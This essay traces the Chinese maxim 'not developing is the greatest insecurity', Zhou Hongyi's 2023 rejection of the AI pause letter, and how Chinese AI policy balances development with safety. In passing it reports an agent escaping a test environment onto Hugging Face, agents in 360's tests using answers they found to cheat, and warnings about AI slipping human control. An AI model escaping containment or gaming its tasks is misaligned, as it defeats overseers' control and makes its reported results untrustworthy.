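# "Not developing is the greatest insecurity": the Chinese maxim on falling behind in AI

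## What does the maxim mean, and did Xi Jinping say it?

The Chinese political maxim 不发展是最大的不安全, "not developing is the greatest insecurity", means that a country endangers itself more by failing to develop than by living with the risks of development. In official writing, it usually refers to the national economy. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, applied it to large AI models in March 2023, when he rejected the "pause letter". The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had used that letter to ask laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

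No known speech or article by Xi Jinping uses the maxim's wording, though it sounds like him. Xi, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, often speaks about development and security together. His closest known statement, from 2014, is milder and narrower.

### One word for safety and security

Word by word, *bu* (不) is "not", *fazhan* (发展) is "develop" or "development", *shi* (是) is "is", *zuida de* (最大的) is "the greatest", and *bu anquan* (不安全) is "unsafe" or "insecure", used here as a noun. A common variant adds *cai* (才) before *shi* to correct the listener, implying that the real danger is failure to develop and not whatever they had been worrying about.

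The Chinese does not specify who is failing to develop, or what, and translators have filled the gap differently. *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (Global Times, 2023) translates Zhou's sentence as "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development", which is about development in general. On the same day, Liu (2023) reported in China Daily, in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, that Zhou saw the biggest risk in not developing "these models", which is about a single technology.

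*Anquan* is harder to translate because it covers both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from threats). The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era") uses the word when counting workplace accidents (21,800 in 2024) and when discussing food, medicines, nuclear plants and the Party's hold on power. One sentence on the country's risks lists core technologies that foreigners still control alongside natural disasters, industrial accidents and violent crime. The white paper names AI as one of twenty fields that are part of national security.

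A Chinese speaker can use the same adjective for a faulty AI system and for a country that has no good AI systems. The maxim seems paradoxical if the adjective is translated as "unsafe", since a model that nobody builds cannot have an accident, but translating it as "insecure" makes the maxim a familiar claim about weak states. A Chinese listener does not have to choose between these meanings, so the two dangers can seem like degrees of the same thing. But they are different dangers, because engineers deal with a faulty system by testing and repairing it, while a government deals with national weakness by investing. Someone who argues that the weakness is worse than the fault needs a reason other than the shared word.

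### From Deng's "hard truth" to the five-year plan

The maxim descends from a line that Deng Xiaoping, the leader behind China's market reforms, used on his tour of southern China in 1992: 发展才是硬道理, "development is the hard truth". He was defending growth and reform and didn't mention security in that line, but security was part of the reasoning of the period. The commentary in *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*, the Center for Strategic Translation's American translation of a Party manual, describes the leadership's bet: as long as the Party held power it could tolerate unbalanced growth, private wealth would turn into national strength, and a strong China could then hold off any challenger. Superiors judged local officials by their area's growth figures. On this view, growth delivers security by itself, and nobody has to plan for the two together.

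Xi treated security as a priority alongside development. On 15 April 2014 he addressed the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission, a new Party body meant to unify the leadership of security work. He told officials to take both development and security seriously, because development is the foundation of security (发展是安全的基础) and security is the condition for development. Only a rich country can build a strong army, he added, and only a strong army can defend the country. The passage appears in the Institute of Party History and Literature's *习近平关于总体国家安全观论述摘编* (2018), the official collection of his remarks on national security.

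Xi delivered the line that people remember five weeks later, on 21 May 2014, at a summit on Asian security in Shanghai attended by leaders and representatives of 47 countries and international organisations. The Chinese text, *积极树立亚洲安全观 共创安全合作新局面* (Xi 2014), says 发展就是最大安全, "development is the greatest security", but limits this with the phrase "for most Asian countries" (对亚洲大多数国家来说). The line belongs to a passage on "sustainable" security, which Xi defined as giving development and security equal weight. Just before it, he repeated the two clauses from April and illustrated them by saying that the tree of peace cannot grow on barren land and that development bears no fruit amid the flames of war. His practical advice was to improve people's livelihoods, narrow the gap between rich and poor and integrate the region's economies. He was talking about poverty and conflict among neighbours, not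 risky technology.

The formula the Party later adopted gives development and security more equal weight than the remembered line does. "Coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全) means officials must pursue the two goals together; the Center for Strategic Translation translates the same words as "integration". Xi used an early version in a speech on foreign policy in November 2014, and his report to the Party congress in October 2017 called it a major principle of government. It became central to economic planning in 2020. Jie Dalei, in *理论视野下的安全与发展* ("Security and Development in Theoretical Perspective"), identifies 29 October as the important date, when a plenum, or full meeting, of the Party's Central Committee approved its proposals for the 2021–2025 plan. The committee had spoken of coordination before, but now it made it part of the guiding ideology for economic and social development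 and gave it its own section. In December Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to seek a "dynamic balance" between development and security.

Officials whose careers had depended on growth were now told that it was not enough. The Center translated a 2022 study outline on national security that went to Party committees across the country. The outline still calls economic development essential work, but adds that "development and the improvement of material living standards are not everything". The Center's editors explain that a friendly world economy had once let the Party rely on development to advance security. In their account, tariffs, export controls and the pandemic ended that, and officials now also had to use security to protect development.

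The formula remains in force. Chen (2026), the minister of state security, writes in *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* that a later plenum made it a required principle for the 2026–2030 plan. Jin (2026) repeats the point in *以高水平安全护航高质量发展行稳致远*, published in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. The order of the two terms varies. Lu (2026), in *从"两张报表"看总书记强调的发展与安全*, a short People's Daily item on Xi's teaching, puts security first, calling it the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security. It describes officials in Zhejiang province who for more than twenty years have kept two regular reports on their desks, one on the economy and one on public safety.

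### Whose sentence is it?

The negative form is missing from the places where one would first expect it. The opening part of the 2018 collection, which contains Xi's general statements on national security, includes the April 2014 clauses but no version of the maxim. The closest passages that the Center's editors quote from the study outline concern science and technology. The outline expresses a similar idea in different words, calling innovation a matter of survival and warning that without it China will lose out in global competition. This evidence is limited. The collection has 450 passages, most of them on particular fields of security, and stops in March 2018. A single remark elsewhere, or a later speech, could still show that the maxim is Xi's.

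The maxim appears word for word in the State Council Information Office's May 2025 white paper, directly after the statement that high-quality development is the first priority. The white paper explains that when development and reform stall, a country struggles to achieve security and also weakens its foundations. It does not credit the sentence to Xi, although elsewhere it names him as the creator of the whole national security doctrine. In Economic Daily's *实现高质量发展与高水平安全良性互动* (2026), Su Cheng puts Xi's sentences in quotation marks but states the maxim as his own observation about China. A quotation from the leader adds authority to any Party text, so the State Council Information Office and Su would both have had good reason to credit Xi if they had known the words to be his.

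The maxim didn't originate in the white paper either. Zhou had used it two years earlier, as a personal conviction and without mentioning Xi. Who said it first is unknown, and it may be an old saying. Most likely, others inverted Xi's Shanghai line, influenced by Deng's.

Such a reversal changes the meaning. Exercise may do more for a person's health than any other habit, but that doesn't make sitting still the greatest threat to health, because poison is worse. Similarly, development could be a country's best source of security while war, or a disaster caused by development itself, remained the greatest danger. The negative form rules this out by ranking stagnation above every other danger. It also drops the phrase about most Asian countries. Other writers had already stretched the positive form. In *习近平安全观及其时代价值*, Sun, a professor at a Party school in Shanghai, takes the "master key" that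 Xi had offered for Asia's regional problems and applies it to the security of the world. In *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns*, Zhang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, applies the line to China itself, as a large developing country.

Both official texts pair the maxim with a statement that development depends on security, so quoting the maxim alone gives only half of an official position. The white paper's next point is that there can be no high-quality development without high-level security. It also extends Deng's phrase that development is a hard truth, adding that security is a hard truth too, and acknowledges that a country has no fewer problems after it develops than before. Su's article in Economic Daily puts the maxim in the same sentence as a warning that nothing can be done without a safe and stable society.

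### What the maxim leaves out

Jie, who teaches international relations at Peking University, sets aside the Party's vocabulary and asks how development and security can be related. He thinks it is easy to see that they can strengthen each other. Development supports security because wealth is what the American scholar John Mearsheimer calls latent power. Security supports development because nobody could carry on an economic life in the lawless state of nature that Thomas Hobbes imagined. Jie adds that if this were the whole story, there would be nothing to coordinate, since every step towards one goal would bring the other closer.

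Development and security need to be coordinated because they compete for limited resources. Money that a government spends on weapons can't be spent on civilian goods, and Jie recalls that the Soviet Union seriously harmed itself by favouring military and heavy industry for so long. Resilience competes with efficiency because a country becomes more resilient by making things for itself and keeping spare capacity, but more efficient by specialising, depending on others and keeping nothing spare. Jie also expects diminishing returns, so the more a country has already invested in either development or security, the less the next investment in it adds.

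The maxim doesn't account for diminishing returns. "Not developing" is an extreme, and almost anyone would agree that it would put a country in danger, but governments seldom face that choice. They decide whether to accept somewhat more risk for somewhat more development, and knowing that zero development would be terrible does little to help them decide where to stop.

Jie then argues that a country that grows strong may frighten its rivals, fairly or not, and they may try to contain it, so that its pursuit of security ends up damaging its development. Scholars call this the security dilemma. A growing country may also want more before it feels safe. Arnold Wolfers, a classical realist, separated goals of possession, such as territory, from the goal of a favourable environment, and Jie adds a third goal, remaking other countries. His example is the United States, which found more things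 to feel insecure about as it became far stronger. In 1821 John Quincy Adams wanted it to keep out of foreign quarrels. By the 1940s Franklin Roosevelt held that its safety depended on friendly surroundings, and in 2005 George W. Bush set out to end tyranny in the world.

The maxim covers only how development supports security. It leaves out how security supports development, which Xi included in both of his 2014 speeches. It also leaves out the competition over resources and the chance that a country's growth will provoke its rivals.

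Under the maxim, development is also valued for the security it brings. In *Wang Jisi on The Relationship Between National Security and Other National Objectives*, Wang, a senior scholar at Peking University, instead counts wealth, belief, justice and freedom as national aims in their own right and argues that security must have boundaries. Even Zhang, who shares Wang's worry and warns that China must not sacrifice development for security, defends development by calling it the greatest security.

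## What did Zhou Hongyi argue in 2023, and does the argument hold?

Zhou ranked failure to develop above every other danger. His reasons make a reasonable case for building Chinese models but a weak one against the pause letter, whose signatories had not asked China or anyone else to stop developing AI. He also assumed that it was too early to worry about the risks because China was years behind the United States, but that gap has since shrunk to months.

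Zhou had several interests in the question. His company, 360, sells antivirus software and other security products, and by March 2023 it was building a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He also belongs to the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body that meets in Beijing every March, and uses its sessions to propose AI policies.

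### The post of 30 March 2023

Zhou published his answer to the letter on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. As Global Times and Liu reported it, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, is starting an industrial revolution. It will raise productivity and with it the competitiveness of nations, so China must catch up.
2. The evolution of AI no longer depends on any individual's will.
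3. Chinese companies are about two years behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, so it is too early to worry about the risks.
4. Therefore the greatest risk to security is the lack of development.

Zhou had argued the first premise five days earlier at a forum hosted by a State Council research centre. China Banking News (2023) quotes him as ranking GPT above the internet and the iPhone, and comparing the new models to power plants that burn data instead of coal.

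According to Jiang, in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, Zhou predicted that some version between GPT-6 and GPT-8 would become conscious and might even evolve into a new species. Both state media reports leave out this prediction, the most surprising part of the post. Zhou added that "no one has a definitive answer" to the security challenges AI would bring. So he took the danger seriously, and expected something at least as strange as the signatories did within a few versions of the current model, but he still considered falling behind the greater risk.

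A week later, China Daily (2023) reported that other leading Chinese technology firms also opposed pausing or slowing AI development and promised more work on responsible AI instead.

### What the letter asked for

The signatories wrote that they wanted to pause only systems beyond GPT-4, not AI development in general. Laboratories would use the pause to agree on safety protocols that outside experts could audit, and research on making existing systems more accurate and reliable would continue. The Future of Life Institute summed up its reason as "Our societies need time to adapt."

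The pause therefore never threatened most of the economic benefit in Zhou's first premise. Industrial revolutions take decades and depend on how widely people use a technology, while the letter concerned only a few months of training the most advanced models. In a May 2023 interview with the Chinese edition of the Global Times (Zhang Ni and Yang Shasha's *环球时报专访AI业内人士*), Zhou gave many Chinese models 60 or 70 points to GPT-4's 100, but said the difference would hardly show once companies had adapted the models to particular industries. If he was right, a country could have much of its industrial revolution with models that the pause would not have affected.

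Zhou could have made a good objection about how the pause would end, but he didn't. The signatories asked for "at least six months", with no upper limit, and they wanted protocols that would make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, which nobody knew how to write. A six-month pause might therefore have turned into a much longer one.

Zhou's second premise is true but doesn't answer the letter. No individual can halt AI, which is why the signatories asked for a public and verifiable pause by all the key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Andrew Ng, a prominent American AI researcher whom Jiang also quotes, made a stronger version of the objection because he addressed what governments can and should do, which Zhou treats as settled. Ng thought a moratorium was unrealistic unless governments stepped in, and that it would set a terrible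 precedent if they did, because they would be halting technologies they didn't understand.

### "Too early to worry"

The third premise undermines Zhou's argument. If Chinese companies were two years behind GPT-4, a ban on training anything stronger would not have affected them. They could have kept working while the American laboratories waited, and a six-month pause would have cut their lag from about 24 months to 18. Zhou saw this, and told his followers that a pause wouldn't hinder China from developing its own models. The maxim is therefore no argument against the letter, because the pause it proposed would not have stopped China from developing.

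The premise also stops being true as the gap closes. Li reported that Zhou said he wanted to take back the claim about two years on 13 June 2023, within eleven weeks of making it, when 360 presented its own chatbot. Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, quotes him as putting Chinese models level with GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, and gaining on GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination". He didn't say that this brought the time to worry closer.

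His estimates have varied with the occasion, and the optimistic one came at a product launch. In March 2024, just after OpenAI showed its video generator Sora, he told China Daily (2024) that Chinese companies would find it hard to surpass GPT-4 for now and might need one to two years to close the gap. By November he thought the gap was narrower than people assumed and lay mainly in computing power, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path* (2024).

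In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones, and far beyond GPT-4. *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026) reports that Zhou put the difference in capability at 20–30% in June, though such a percentage can't be converted into months. In an October interview, TMTPost's *周鸿祎谈AI* (2026), he said that Chinese models had at least reached the threshold of the world's first tier. He thinks the gap in algorithms is narrowing and that the shortage of computing power is what holds China back. By his 2023 reasoning, Chinese developers should have started worrying some time ago.

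The argument also has a problem that doesn't depend on the size of the gap. A company with a weak model may have little to fear from that model, but someone else's model can still harm the people around the company. If an American system escaped its operators' control, China's two-year lag would not protect anyone in China.

### Which risk is the greatest?

To call one risk the greatest, Zhou needed some idea of how likely each danger was and how much harm it would do, but he estimated neither. If loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, would do a hundred times as much harm as falling behind, it would be the greater risk unless it was also at least a hundred times less likely. The hundredfold figure is only an illustration, but Zhou's prediction of a new species is a reason to think loss of control would do much more harm than falling behind.

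Falling behind hurts one country, which can catch up later, as Chinese AI companies largely have. Loss of control over an AI system could hurt every country, including those that never built it, and might be permanent.

Zhou's ranking is easier to defend as advice to a country that is behind. In 2023 the most powerful systems were American, so a Chinese pause would have done little for the world's safety, and China alone would have suffered from the delay. A government can reasonably care more about the danger it can reduce. But the closer Chinese laboratories come to the most capable models, the more their own caution affects whether anyone loses control of one. The case for putting development first is therefore weaker now than when Zhou made it.

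### Zeng Yi's reply

Some Chinese researchers signed the letter. Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and served on a UNESCO expert group on the subject, explained his signature to the Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao in May 2023. He said generative models were improving so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He also said companies were all rushing into large models, and few said how they would prevent harm. He considered a pause necessary and thought six months too short to understand the risks and guard against them, but much better than no preparation.

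Zeng disagreed with Zhou about when AI could become dangerous. He didn't believe that current systems understood anything, and in an article that June he argued that a system without understanding can make mistakes people cannot predict and may threaten human survival without being aware of it. On that view, AI could be dangerous before GPT-8 and without becoming conscious.

He also rejected the idea of a choice between development and safety. He wrote that controlling the risks is meant to keep AI's development steady and healthy. He told Wen Hui Bao that each technical advance needs a matching advance in ethics and safety, and that governance had become a compulsory question for AI's future. In the same newspaper, Liang Zheng, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University, gave the example of cars, which had brakes before they went on sale in large numbers and got airbags much later. Liang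 was more relaxed than Zeng about the danger, but his example fits both their views. It shows that safety work can accompany a growing industry, but not that the industry ever needs to stop, which was the harder part of what Zeng had signed.

Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, made a related argument in September 2026, with more evidence to draw on. In 2024 he had signed a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that set red lines for AI, including self-replication, deception and seeking power. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that acts on its own to complete tasks, broke out of a closed test environment and into the open-source platform Hugging Face. Zhang told an interviewer that AI might already have crossed some of the red lines, as China.com's *专家称AI安全投入远远不够* (2026) reports. He wants to shift more effort from extending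 what models can do to testing them. He also thinks it short-sighted to treat technology that affects humanity's safety as a zero-sum contest, and calls for international oversight.

### The best case for Zhou

Zhou's argument is stronger if "insecurity" means that a country is open to attack and has no comparable technology of its own. He made this case himself in a June 2026 speech, which Caijing carried as a company press release, *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026). He was responding to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that finds software flaws and works out how to exploit them.

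Zhou said attackers and defenders had stayed roughly in balance for thirty years because only a few top specialists and state teams could regularly find serious flaws. AI makes the search fast and cheap, so whoever has a model that can do it can list flaws in another country's systems that the country itself doesn't know about. Zhou called this a second "one-way transparency". The first came from foreign hacking groups that hid inside Chinese networks for years, and 360 spent two decades learning to detect them. He concluded that China must have its own Mythos to find and repair its flaws before others use them.

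A country can't rely on buying this protection, because Anthropic restricted access to the model and, as Zhou noted, the Americans were using it to protect their own infrastructure. This is the most convincing version of the maxim as applied to AI, because it explains how lacking a technology creates a specific danger.

It supports less than the maxim claims, though. At the same event, 360 presented its own flaw-finding system, Tulongfeng, and said it had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105. Zhou described it as equal to Mythos. He also said China shouldn't copy the foreign reliance on sheer computing power, and that 360 had instead combined models with expert knowledge and databases of known flaws. If that is right, a country can defend itself with models that are 20–30% behind, and being somewhat behind is not the catastrophe that "greatest insecurity" suggests. If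 it is wrong, there is more reason to match American models, but also more reason to doubt 360's product. In 2023, one could also have answered that a pause binding everyone would hold back the attackers too, but that answer is less useful now that Mythos exists.

The other half of the case is about rules. *A Reshaped World?*, a paper by scholars at Huaqiao University, argues that leadership in AI will affect the distribution of power between countries, partly because leaders can set technical standards. Zhou made a similar point in October 2026, when he compared the leading American laboratories to a nuclear club eager for non-proliferation. He suspects that they call for strict regulation partly to stop latecomers from catching up. The comparison has some force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, and China qualifies because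 it tested one in 1964. But a country that wants a say in the rules presumably wants some rules, and the treaty China joined restricts its members' behaviour. Wanting influence over the rules is a reason to build the technology, but it gives little guidance on how fast to build it or when to stop.

### From "too early" to "certain"

Zhou's view of the danger has changed more than his view of the policy. In 2025 he was mostly concerned with hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. He told Global Times in *'Using AI to secure AI' in large language model applications* (2025) that such errors could do harm in lawmaking or business, but were inseparable from a model's intelligence and could help scientists imagine new drug molecules. He wanted regulators to tolerate minor mistakes and give companies time to correct them. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025)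 also reports his view that nobody should restrict models' creativity merely for the sake of accuracy.

That May he proposed modelling this leniency on the "safe harbour" principle of the early internet, which protected platforms from liability for what their users posted if the platforms removed it when notified. He still wanted rules, but ones that would leave companies room to innovate. According to Gu (2025), in *2025上合组织论坛*, he wanted the tolerance to apply above a minimum level of safety, and he also asked for common technical standards and a clear regulatory framework.

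Zhou's technical remedy, "using AI to secure AI", is a specialised security model that monitors other models, the company documents they draw on and the agents that act for them, because human staff and older security software can't keep up. 360 sells such models, and Gu mentions customers in government, energy, finance and education. Ma (2026) reports in *Framework for AI expansion mooted* that Zhou asked the authorities in March 2026 to support companies with both security and AI capabilities, which describes 360. This doesn't make the remedy wrong, but Zhou's company profits both when China builds more AI and when it worries about AI.

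AI agents changed what Zhou worried about, because an agent that fails can send an email or stop a production line, whereas a chatbot that fails gives a wrong answer. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, he argued that the competition had moved to deployment and security, according to Jiemian's *周鸿祎：AI竞争进入拼落地、拼安全阶段* (2026). In September he called for controls that would let people audit agents, intervene and cut them off, as Yicai's *周鸿祎呼吁网安行业尽快形成AI漏洞发现、自动化防御* (2026) reports. Later that month, he listed loss of control as one of three threats from AI at a public security forum, according to a press release on Caijing's website.

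By October Zhou was calling loss of control certain and telling TMTPost that only the amount of harm was in doubt. He said that an agent needs a goal and training rewards it for reaching that goal, so a strong enough goal can override the moral rules that developers add. In 360's own tests, agents that found the answers to a task in another folder used them to cheat. Zhou counts hallucinations and misuse by criminals as loss of control, and a claim that covers small failures is easier to call certain. He compares the mildest cases to losing a pet mouse and the worst to losing a tiger. He doubts that today's systems would cause a catastrophe, but thinks that much of what now sounds exaggerated could be real in two or three years if AI becomes good at improving itself.

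He also disagreed with people in China who dismiss AI safety as an American trick, a second "Star Wars" programme meant to mislead a rival. He called that view one-sided and said the danger was real, even if American companies exaggerated it for publicity. This is far from "too early to worry", but he still doesn't propose slowing down. Instead, he proposes other AI agents that guard the dangerous ones and can shut them off.

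Zhou seems to have kept the ranking as well. Insider Monkey, an American investment website, reports him as saying that the biggest security risk in AI is to fall behind. The article calls Joe Biden a former president, so it dates from 2025 or later, but the original remark has not been traced, and its date and exact wording are uncertain. If the wording is right, it differs from what he wrote in 2023. A country can stop "not developing" by its own efforts, but it can still fall behind if its rivals develop faster.

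## How far does Chinese AI policy follow the maxim?

Chinese AI policy follows the maxim more in its priorities than in its words. The leadership puts most of its effort into building and using AI, and the binding rules place few requirements on companies while they train powerful models. But Xi and the Politburo pair development with safety rather than ranking failure to develop above the dangers of AI, and in 2026 Xi began to warn in public about loss of control. The government also restricts companies where a chatbot's output might threaten the Party, which fits poorly with the maxim.

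### Who applies the maxim to AI?

The most prominent recent use of the maxim is in the headline of Xu's *对话龚克* (2026) ("In Conversation with Gong Ke"), an interview published by the business magazine Caixin on 28 October 2026. Gong runs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University. The headline contains both the maxim and a demand that AI development be united with safety. Neither is in quotation marks, and Xu summarizes Gong's view more mildly, writing that people can't insist on absolute safety and stand still because of it. The maxim may therefore be an editor's wording and not Gong's.

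The difference matters because someone can hold the milder view, which rejects absolute safety, without ranking the risks. They accept some risk, as every driver does, but can still think an AI disaster would be worse than slow progress. Gong's proposals fit this view. He wants governance that adapts quickly, ethical rules built into engineering, and monitoring of a model throughout its life. According to Nankai University's account of a July interview, he had told the English edition of Global Times that AI must serve sustainable human development, and that its move into robots and other machines creates new safety problems.

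Chen Gang, the Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region bordering Vietnam, made a point similar to the maxim without quoting it. At a meeting of Chinese and Southeast Asian ministers on 17 September 2026, he said that AI's risks are not a reason to give up developing it, and that people must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. Meng (2026), in *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展*, reports that the ministers agreed on five points, one of which was not to give up AI. Guangxi has a stake in AI development because it plans to adapt AI from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou for customers in Southeast Asia.

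Chen rejected only the extreme of abandoning AI. His image of a driver is compatible with considerable caution, and perhaps with the slower pace that Anthropic's chief executive had just called for.

The clearest official use of the maxim is still in the State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper, which applied it to China's development as a whole. Among the prominent figures who have applied it to AI, Zhou is still the only one whose own wording is certain.

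### How do the leaders rank development and safety?

Xi came closest to the spirit of the maxim on 25 April 2025, when he chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures the leadership on one policy subject and Xi gives a speech. The public knows the speech only from a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* gives in Chinese and English. Most of the summary is about catching up. Xi said that China still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies, told officials to face the gaps and redouble their efforts, and singled out advanced chips and basic software.

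In one passage, Xi said that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and unprecedented risks. He wanted officials to speed up work on laws and ethical rules and to build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The introduction to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, describes Xi as emphasising superiority in AI and also mentioning risk. That fairly reflects how much he said about each, but the amount is weak evidence of which he ranked higher, because a government has more to do when it builds an industry than when it states that the industry must be safe.

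The five-year plan for 2026–2030 has a similar balance. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a close reading by the newsletter AI Safety in China, found 30 mentions of AI. The planners want AI throughout the economy and call for "exploring pathways" to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual work. They also ask for risk management over the whole life of AI systems, but the only risks they name are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. The head of the state planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030. Superiors can judge officials far more easily by output figures like this than by whether they prevented accidents.

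Official commentary often treats safety as a way to support development. The headline of a June 2026 People's Daily article, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展*, calls for high-level security to "escort" high-quality AI development, which implies that security matters but development is the goal. Jin Guanping's commentary *合力共筑人工智能安全屏障* discusses a Politburo meeting that planned new forms of the "smart economy" and also called for better AI governance. Jin takes this to mean that development and regulation matter equally, and wants officials to leave room for trial and error while holding a minimum standard of safety.

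Xi went further on safety on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (Xi, 2026), he made four proposals, with innovation first and safety second. He called for AI to remain "always under human control" and, in the same passage, opposed "overstretching" national security. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) explains that China has long made this complaint about American-led restrictions on technology.

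In the Chinese text of the speech, Xi says that China has always given development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). This is his clearest statement on how the two rank, and it contradicts the maxim, at least in words. He then compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The official English version omits the equal weighting and says instead that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development".

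The translation also weakens a sentence near the end. In Chinese, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control. He ties the amount of caution to the speed of progress, which the maxim doesn't do, but he doesn't say how fast AI should advance. A government could fully comply with his sentence by expanding its safety work every year without ever asking a laboratory to delay development.

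Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. She doubts that it settles what he fears, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. She finds it unclear whether the leaders worry about systems that pursue the wrong goals. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and pay more attention now because the models are near the frontier. Zhou's "too early to worry" rests on the same reasoning, but the officials seem to have changed their view when the gap closed. Lu leaves open whether they did so from conviction or to win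 influence abroad.

The strongest warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article adds that in an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that people didn't intend and even threaten human survival. This view is hard to reconcile with the maxim that not developing is the greatest insecurity.

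Qing still calls for coordinating development and security rather than putting safety first. The essay proposes reasonable room for industry to experiment and safety red lines, which it doesn't specify. Because trust between the major powers is low, Qing would begin international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic, but it postpones work on the most serious danger the essay describes.

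Qing also sees harm in a lack of development. The essay cites World Bank figures in which a few rich countries account for 87% of large models and 91% of AI venture capital, and argues that countries without AI will have little say in its rules. But it presents this as an injustice that other countries should help correct, and doesn't use it to argue that AI is less dangerous.

### What do the binding rules require?

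The regulation of chatbots offers a better test than speeches, because it shows what officials gave up when the two goals conflicted. On 11 April 2023, twelve days after Zhou's post, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. It issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, with six other agencies in July. The changes favoured developers:

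| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Exempt if the organisation doesn't serve the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more so |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
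| Prohibited output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must act promptly and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any service opens to the public | For services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan under certain conditions | No fines of their own; penalties under existing laws |

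The final text also says that the state gives development and security equal weight, the phrase Xi used in Shanghai three years later. In 2023 the phrase accompanied a loosening of the rules, which partly supports the view that development comes first in practice. But no developer could have guaranteed that a language model's output was true, so some of the changes may only have made the rules possible to follow.

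The regulators loosened only some of the rules. Providers must still uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion must still undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These duties take companies time and money, but the government treats a threat to the Party's political control as a good reason to delay a product, even if that slows development.

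Later rules have mostly dealt with particular uses of AI. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, lists the main rules in a People's Daily article translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). They include the 2023 measures and rules on facial recognition and on labels for AI-generated content. The number of rules is growing, and The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) describes a government that wants to lead the world in AI while making companies obey an increasingly complex set of rules. But a more complex set of rules does not necessarily protect people better from the most powerful systems. Lu finds that China concentrates on the safety of applications and imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build applications.

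The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, covers more kinds of danger but is less binding. According to Meng, it updates the classification of AI risks and suggests technical and administrative responses. Regulators may later turn these suggestions into standards or rules, but until then the framework is more a record of Chinese experts' concerns than a set of requirements for companies.

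### Should an AI law put safety first?

China has no comprehensive AI law. In March 2026 the legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, in nearly the same words as the year before. AI Safety in China concluded that a general law wasn't imminent and that legislators would probably keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they had with the Cybersecurity Law. The planning agency has pushed harder, calling in March for progress on legislation and a system to prevent and control AI risks. On 3 November it said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, as ifeng reported in "China fits AI with a 'safety valve'", but this doesn't settle what a law would forbid.

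In March 2025, Chen Gang, a deputy to the National People's Congress, advised lawmakers to handle problems as they emerged and hold off on AI legislation until the technology matured. He argued that laws could backfire if they came too early and proved unenforceable (Zou, 2025, *Senior Guangxi official suggests using AI to combat telecom fraud*). His argument differs from the maxim because he objected to bad law rather than to safety.

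Miao proposes a middle course, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product on a limited scale while regulators exempt it from some of the usual rules. Beijing opened one for AI training data in 2024. A sandbox suits products whose failures stay small and local, but it is less suitable for an AI system that might break out of its test environment and so escape the limits on the trial.

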